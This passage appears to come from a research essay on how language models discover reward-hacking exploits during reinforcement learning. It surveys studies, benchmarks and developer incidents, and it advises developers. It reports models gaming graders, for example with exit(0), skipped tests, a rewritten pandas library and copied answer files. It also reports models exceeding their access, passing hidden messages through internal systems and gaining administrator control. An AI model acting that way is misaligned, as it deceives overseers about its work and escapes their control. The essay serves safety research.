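A follow-up by EleutherAI suggests that transfer reaches simple exploits first. Fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b produced two simpler kinds of exploit at the first saved step. Four generally more complicated kinds, including one that hides code in Python's import system, first appeared at step 25, at a rate of one in a thousand. By step 228 the model used them on 44% of attempts. But the write-up is inconsistent about whether the model had trained on the kinds it was tested on, so some of this may be ordinary learning rather than transfer. Even if it hadn't trained on them, all the problems shared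 a style and format, which makes transfer easier.

### Where the large models' exploits carried over

Yudelson and Ivanov trained models that found their exploits through reinforcement learning, so their results are more directly relevant to how models discover exploits. They tested GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on environments held out from training.

| Test environment | What the model could exploit | Result after training |
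|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | a scoring rule stated in the prompt | more exploits |
| ImpossibleBench | programming tests that contradict the instructions, so only cheating passes | more exploits |
| Stockfish | a chess game against a strong program, which the model can win by cheating | more exploits |
| Extra processors | a speed test, by taking more processors than allowed | steadily more exploits during training |
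| `log_hacks` | a flaw similar to some in the training tasks | far below the 100% they expected |
| `maze` | a reward function stored in a file that the model could find | few exploits |
| `num_guessing` | a high-paying action that the model has to come across | few exploits |

In the processor test, the models mostly used an exploit that nobody had planned for. They did the long calculations before the timer started and reused the results while it ran. The training tasks contained a similar trick, so the models might have been applying a method they already knew to a new task.

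In `maze` and `num_guessing`, the models often failed because they explored too little. In `maze`, the model could have found the reward function in the file system and seen how to game it, and it succeeded the few times it looked. In `num_guessing`, both models chose the highest-reward action whenever they found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Yudelson and Ivanov read the transcripts and found that the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. Sometimes that exploit worked, and sometimes the model had misjudged what would earn reward. In the training environments, by contrast, the models tried several strategies until one succeeded.

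Most of the successes are in environments where the weakness is easy to see. School of Reward Hacks tasks state it in the prompt, and ImpossibleBench tasks have tests that visibly conflict with the instructions. Training seems to have made the models more willing to try exploits in general, but they became more likely to think of an exploit only if it resembled one they had learned.

*It's Just a Small Weapon*, by another team, reports similarly uneven results for a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20b, trained on some of the same environments. The model's exploit rate rose from 3% to 38% on the version of ImpossibleBench built from short programming puzzles, but only slightly on the version built from real software repairs. It also rose only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, where the model already exploited often.

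The same team trained copies of the model to follow written rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to exploit programming tasks. But after the same reinforcement learning, they exploited about half as often on School of Reward Hacks as the model without the rules. Any exploiting that carried over from programming to text was too weak to cancel the effect of the rule training.

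### A set of tricks or a drive to search?

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned reusable techniques, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, and a slight preference for using them over honest work. If the models had learned a general drive for reward, exploit rates should have risen fairly evenly wherever reward could be gamed, but they did not.

They concede that other explanations are possible:

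- **Too little training.** A longer run, more seeds or better settings might have produced a stronger drive.
- **Mostly software tasks.** Tricks learned on software may simply fit other software best. But exploits also rose on the parts of School of Reward Hacks that have nothing to do with programming, so something broader must have carried over.
- **A length penalty.** Training took a little reward away for longer answers, which could have discouraged searching.
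- **Ability.** The models may not have been capable enough to generalize further.

The length penalty could matter more than its size suggests. Once a model exploits a training problem in every rollout, all the rollouts earn the same reward for passing, so their total rewards differ only by the length penalty. GRPO would then magnify even a tiny penalty, just as it can magnify a tiny bonus, and reinforce the shortest exploit. The model would learn to stop after the first trick that works, which is how these models behaved in the new environments. A run without the penalty would show whether the penalty caused this behavior.

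A much larger experiment at Anthropic gives some support to the first explanation. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments known to be exploitable. In a simulated security test, the model attacked a package server, stole credentials and moved from machine to machine to reach the answer key. It clearly didn't stop at its first idea. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model behaved well in tests without an obvious grader, so the tendency still depended on having one. The experiment differs from Yudelson and Ivanov's in the model, the environments and the amount of training, and any of these could account for the greater persistence.

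The kind of training might matter as well as the amount. Liu and colleagues trained a model to find loopholes in historical regulations, then tested it on two sets of invented regulations with planted loopholes. The best saved copy found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those sets, which found about 52%. However, choosing the best copy after seeing the test results biases the comparison in its favor. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the historical cases, where closing one loophole left others to find, so the model had to keep adapting. That would reward searching for new loopholes over repeating a trick.

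### How to tell the two apart

A higher exploit rate on new tasks doesn't prove that learning one exploit helps a model find others, because a model that has memorized enough tricks will often have one that fits. *Countdown-Code* reports that its models switched from rewriting a checker to hardcoding answers and interprets this as a sign of a general disposition, but hardcoding is a common shortcut that the models could have known already.

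One way to test this is to vary how hard the loophole is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did this for Wordle by hiding a file with the solution at six levels of difficulty, from in plain view to encrypted in a maze of folders, and gave each of five models 30 attempts per level. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5 used the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other. The study did not train the models on exploits. Running the test before and after such training would show whether a model learns to search harder for exploits or only to use the ones that are easy to find.

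Another approach is to change what the model believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers measure how far the model follows the grader by the difference in how often the two copies use the style, which they call the grader gap.

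They measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit graders. Like Yudelson and Ivanov's models, these started from GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120b and far less for Kimi. Learning a set of tricks wouldn't make a model change its coding style to suit a grader, so GPT-OSS-120b seems to have learned something more general. But a model doesn't need to search for flaws to choose a style, so it could be strongly guided by what the grader rewards and still be poor at finding flaws.

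The most direct test of whether learning one exploit helps a model discover others would be a second round of reinforcement learning. Experimenters could train one copy of a model until it exploits a loophole, train an identical copy with that loophole closed, and then train both in a new environment where none of the learned tricks work. Djinn suits this test because each of its flawed graders is vulnerable to only one kind of exploit. If the first copy started with a higher propensity to exploit and reached onset sooner, it would have learned something that helps with finding exploits in general.

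The experimenters would have to sample many attempts from both copies before the second round, because a few hundred could show no transfer even in a model that was about to discover the exploit.

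## What does the exploration bottleneck imply for frontier training?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, could draw two conclusions from the exploration bottleneck. The hopeful one is that it protects them, because a flaw in a grader does no harm if the model never writes an answer that exploits it. The other is that it only delays exploits, and a large enough training run will outlast the delay. Which one is right depends on how long the delay is compared with a frontier run, and on whether anything about frontier models shortens it.

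Developers' own reports suggest that the exploration bottleneck delays, rather than prevents, the discovery of loopholes that are easy to find. There is much less evidence about exploits that take several unusual steps.

### Did Claude struggle to find exploits?

The most direct evidence that the exploration bottleneck protects frontier training is a secondhand claim by Yudelson and Ivanov, given without a source, that Anthropic had difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without help. Anthropic's use of prompts and invented documents to supply exploits doesn't prove that Claude had this difficulty. A team studying what happens after a model learns to cheat needs the cheating to happen in every run, so it might supply the exploits even if Claude sometimes found them alone.

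However, Anthropic has found reward exploits in its ordinary training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to exploit graders, which the company didn't detect until late in training. By spring 2026, exploits and faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

Both accounts can be true. In the study, Claude had to find three particular exploits, one of them a file that falsifies the test report. In ordinary training, any exploit in any environment counts, so the model has many more chances to find one.

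### What developers have seen in their own runs

The clearest account of discovery in a frontier run comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed, and it found two exploits that worked in nearly every environment. One was to exit early with `exit(0)`, and the other was to raise a `SkipTest` exception, which makes the test framework skip a test instead of failing it. According to the paper, once a general exploit appears, training quickly reinforces it until it affects nearly every environment. The exploit rate fell steeply each time staff patched the flaw.

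Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the same early exit in their study of planted exploits. The open models that the UK AI Security Institute tested never used it unless a prompt or document had described it. An exploit that looks out of reach in one setting can therefore be common in another, and failing to find it in a small experiment is weak evidence about a frontier run. Baker and colleagues don't report how often their model wrote `exit(0)` before the exploit took over, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model found it because it was already inclined to try it or because it made so many attempts.

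The same model also found narrower exploits, which caused smaller spikes. It decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and it wrote its own version of the pandas library to replace the functions that checked its work. OpenAI didn't let it edit the test files, so on some problems it edited a library that the tests relied on.

Other developers have seen models look up the answer. In *Maco-RL*, models copied existing solutions during both training and evaluation. In one training environment, a model took the code from a leftover build folder. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar leak in environments built from GitHub projects, where a single command could show the official fix. The team blocked that route, but many new exploits emerged later in training. The model reconnected its local copy to GitHub or downloaded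 the project's history with other tools, until the team blocked every command that combined a network tool with a repository link. Training may have made the model search harder. Alternatively, the model may have occasionally used these other routes all along, and they spread once the easiest one stopped earning reward, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning pattern.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had learned the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also added excessive disclaimers to its answers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Neither exploit takes ingenuity, since models often write comments and caveats. The model could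 probably have produced both from the first training step, like the padded biographies in the experiments by Wong and colleagues.

Another case comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. The survey cites a talk by OpenAI staff about models that exploited an internal software-management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training reinforced this behaviour, but the survey doesn't show that the intrusions raised any training reward, so it isn't clear that they count as discovery in the sense used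 here.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of such problems. This contradicts the strongest version of the protection argument, which predicts few or no exploits in these runs.

Developers' reports don't show how many loopholes the bottleneck keeps models from finding, because developers can report only the exploits they detect, and a loophole that no model finds doesn't appear in the logs. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use, but that figure combines environments open to reward hacking with ones that were broken or misconfigured. Anthropic doesn't report the share of known loopholes that no model exploited during training, which would be a useful number.

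### What a hundred million rollouts would change

Scale is the most obvious reason to expect the protection to fail. Suppose a frontier run has 100 million rollouts, a hypothetical figure about five times the total of all 325 runs by Deng and colleagues. An exploit with a propensity of one in a million had about a 5% chance of appearing in 51,200 rollouts, but it would appear about 100 times in the frontier run. The chance that it never appears is e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

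An exploit could appear 100 times during a run and still not become common. If the run has 10,000 steps of 10,000 rollouts each, the exploit appears in about one step in every hundred. When it does, it may be the only success in its group and get a large advantage, but the software averages the update over the hundreds of groups in the batch. About 99 updates without the exploit follow, and if they make it slightly less likely, that can cancel the gain.

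The two growth models from the earlier section give very different estimates for rare exploits. If we match both to Qwen3-4B, whose test overwrite started at 0.09% and took over around step 90, the p² model predicts that a one-in-a-million exploit needs about 80,000 steps to take over, eight times the length of this run. The logistic model predicts about 180 steps. That can't be right, because the logistic model assumes the exploit grows even in steps where no rollout contains it. But real takeovers of rare words came sooner than the p² model predicted, so 80,000 may be too high. Nobody has published a measurement for an exploit close to this rare.

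Adding more problems to each step helps less than one might expect, because ten times as many rollouts contain ten times as many exploits, but each exploit counts for a tenth as much in the averaged update. A longer run helps more. So do more rollouts per problem, because a lone success then gets a larger advantage.

The variety of tasks also matters. If the run divides its 100 million rollouts evenly among 1,000 environments, each gets 100,000. An exploit that works in only one environment, with a propensity of one in a million there, has about a 10% chance of appearing. If every environment had its own such exploit, the model would find about 95 of them, mostly just once each, which is far too few rewards for training to reinforce any of them. An exploit like `exit(0)` earns reward in nearly every environment, so nearly all 100 million rollouts are chances to find it. Scale therefore weakens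 the protection mainly against general exploits, which are the kind OpenAI saw spread.

### Text that describes exploits

A frontier model doesn't have to start with a one-in-a-million chance of trying an exploit, since its training text includes papers, blog posts and forum threads about gaming tests. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit graders without demonstrating it, and found that exploitation could go up or down. The Institute's documents also had mixed results, working on the Olmo models but not on GPT-OSS. Text about exploits probably raises the propensity in some models, but nobody has measured how much the ordinary web contributes.

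Text that earlier models wrote may matter more. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training made such mentions more common, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of the resulting answers, which passed on the habit. Similarly, the small models in *Countdown-Code* learned an exploit from a stronger model's answers.

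A delay in finding an exploit is less reassuring when each model learns from the previous one's answers. A single run may end before the model finds the exploit, but the next model can start with a higher propensity for it than its predecessor did. Once one model in the series has found the exploit, its successors may not need to find it again.

### Reasoning about the grader

The sampling arithmetic assumes that models find exploits by chance, which suits a small model that answers without reasoning. A model that reasons first may work the exploit out. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a model that had to repair some code noticed that the tests checked only one function, judged that a genuine solution would be hard, and considered making the verification function always return true. They also report anecdotally that agents discovered more complex exploits as OpenAI scaled up its reinforcement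 learning.

Strong models can use some exploits without being trained on the task. Çağatan and Zhao found that frontier models with no training on their grid puzzles already earned high observed reward while doing poorly on the hidden safety objectives. Rogero reports that when Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 at successive stages of training, it increasingly favoured what it believed the grader would reward over what it believed people wanted. Such a model seems more likely to consider the grader on any given task, which would make it more prone to many exploits at once.

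Yet more capable models don't always exploit more. Rogero lists three comparisons of finished models with conflicting results. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that stronger models generally exploit more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Of the other two comparisons, both benchmarks, ImpossibleBench showed the same trend, except for Claude, and SpecBench showed the opposite. Capability makes exploits easier to work out, but it also lets the model solve more problems honestly, which reduces the advantage an exploit gives in training.

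### Many attempts within one episode

Early experiments gave a model one attempt per problem. If a model can try something, see the result and try again, a single rollout may contain a whole search.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested this on the tasks from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. In one task, the model could earn the reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. After each attempt, the experimenters showed the model its reward. If it was too low, they asked the model to reflect and try again with its earlier attempts still in its context. They did not update the model's parameters.

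OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 sequences. For the stronger models gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. Extra attempts alone can't account for gpt-4o-mini's increase. Zero edits in 10,000 attempts implies a rate below about 3 in 10,000, so even ten independent attempts would produce an edit at most about 0.3% of the time. Reflection also gave the model feedback that honest reporting had failed.

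McKee-Reid and colleagues then used the retries to generate training data, fine-tuning gpt-4o-mini on its successful attempts at each task before moving to the next. The control runs had the same budget of output text but no retries. Two of the three control runs ended early for lack of successful examples, and none produced a model that altered its own reward function. In two of the three runs with retries, the trained model occasionally altered its reward function, even when tested without retries.

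The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about commercial training from such small experiments. Every high-scoring answer in these tasks is an exploit, so the training data contained only exploits, whereas a real run would also reward honest answers. Most training environments also don't show the model its score, although an agent that can run the tests itself learns nearly the same thing.

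Later evidence is mixed. Yudelson and Ivanov's models kept trying until an exploit worked in training, but usually stopped after one attempt in unfamiliar environments. Rogero cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems during an evaluation, not during training, seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the scorer worked.

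However, EleutherAI's Qwen models barely learned to exploit djinn even when they got a second attempt with feedback, and a longer record of past moves didn't help Çağatan and Zhao's models explore.

The difference may lie in what the model can learn from a failed attempt. In the checklist task, the model could see the file it had to change, and it learned from a low score that the honest report was the problem. In djinn, a failed attempt shows that the code was wrong, so the model has no particular reason to examine the grader. Long episodes probably help most when the model can see the loophole and has seen the honest approach fail. Many software tasks meet these conditions, since agents can read the files around them and run tests.

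### Does reinforcement learning raise exploit rates?

If frontier training regularly lets models discover exploits, models that have had more reinforcement learning should exploit new tasks more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on tasks such as searching logs, rebuilding damaged data and speeding up programs. The prompt never mentions exploits, and the shortcuts are ordinary weaknesses, such as a folder of grader files next to the task. In one case, o3 listed the files, found an index containing the answers, and copied them in two commands, while the honest solution takes about eight.

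Each task also has a harder version, with more data or tighter limits but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most informative, because they share an architecture and the same pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of their later training differs. Example answers might have taught R1-Zero to follow a procedure step by step, so the gap could reflect the lack of that training as well as the effects of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap*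 (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the result as suggestive evidence from one model family and recommends quoting the absolute rates beside any multiplier. That seems right, because "23 times as many exploits" doesn't show that V3's rate was close to zero.

V3's low exploit rate is less certain than it looks. Thaman tested ten instances of each kind of task, with six steps each, or 60 observations per kind. A single exploit would then be 1.7%, yet V3's rates on the four kinds of task range from 0.4% to 0.8%, so they must rest on a larger sample or some form of weighting. Still, the gap is too wide for this uncertainty to explain.

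Thaman likewise finds that at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher exploit rate, though the models in each pair differ in many other ways too. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to lead to a high exploit rate, since Thaman describes it as one part of the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never exploited a standard task.

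The benchmark is indirect evidence about how models discover exploits. It measures whether finished models exploit loopholes they probably didn't train on, so a high rate could come from exploits they found in training, from stronger reasoning, or from both. The harder versions are more directly relevant. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on them, and successful honest solutions took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Developers need tasks their models can't yet solve reliably, so they train on the kind of problem where exploits are more common and more strongly reinforced.

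### What follows for developers

A clean short run is weak evidence that a grader is sound. If a run of 76,800 rollouts contains no exploit, the propensity is probably below about 1 in 25,600. An exploit just under that limit would appear about 3,900 times in 100 million rollouts. The limit applies only to the same model with the same prompts and sampling settings, and only to exploits that the detector recognises. The next model may reason better or have read more about exploits. Indirect estimates of the rate can be even more misleading, as EleutherAI's early estimates were far below the true rate.

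Deng and colleagues offer a way to learn more from short runs. They fitted their simulator to runs of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the onset of exploitation in Qwen3-4B under new settings, with a median error of 11.3%. They then used it to search for safer orderings of the training problems. The best ones let training continue 96.6% longer before exploits dominated, while ordering problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse. The loophole stayed open throughout, so reordering only delays exploitation, but that is enough if training finishes first. The simulator must be fitted to runs that contain detected exploits, so developers can't use it to anticipate a loophole that no model has found.

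Developers with limited time should fix the easily found loopholes first, especially those that work across many environments. They can identify these by estimating exposure before training, as Lyu and colleagues did. Tasks that are impossible to solve honestly are also a high priority, because a model can pass them only by exploiting them. Anthropic says that such tasks, along with environments open to cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Early fixes may also prevent later exploits, since a model that learns one exploit often becomes more likely to try others.

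This ranking is based on likelihood, not harm. A rare exploit that attacks outside computers may deserve more attention than a common one that leaves a test function empty. Fixing one loophole can also let the next take its place, so developers should keep monitoring after each patch. Monitoring depends on people as well as software, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. In a later post about the security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

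Experiments that plant or describe an exploit show what happens after discovery, not whether a model would have found the exploit unaided. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments chosen because models had exploited them in real runs or because reviewers had found them exploitable, so the result also doesn't show how often a model would find a loophole in an ordinary collection of environments.

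Liu and colleagues came closer to testing spontaneous discovery by restoring loopholes that lawmakers had left by accident and later closed. But Qwen's training text may have described those loopholes or the amendments that closed them.

A developer can learn more by running the same environment twice, once with the exploit described in the prompt and once without. If the exploit takes over only when the prompt describes it, the grader is unsound and the exploration bottleneck alone is keeping the model from learning the exploit. A longer run, a better model or a leaked description could remove that bottleneck.
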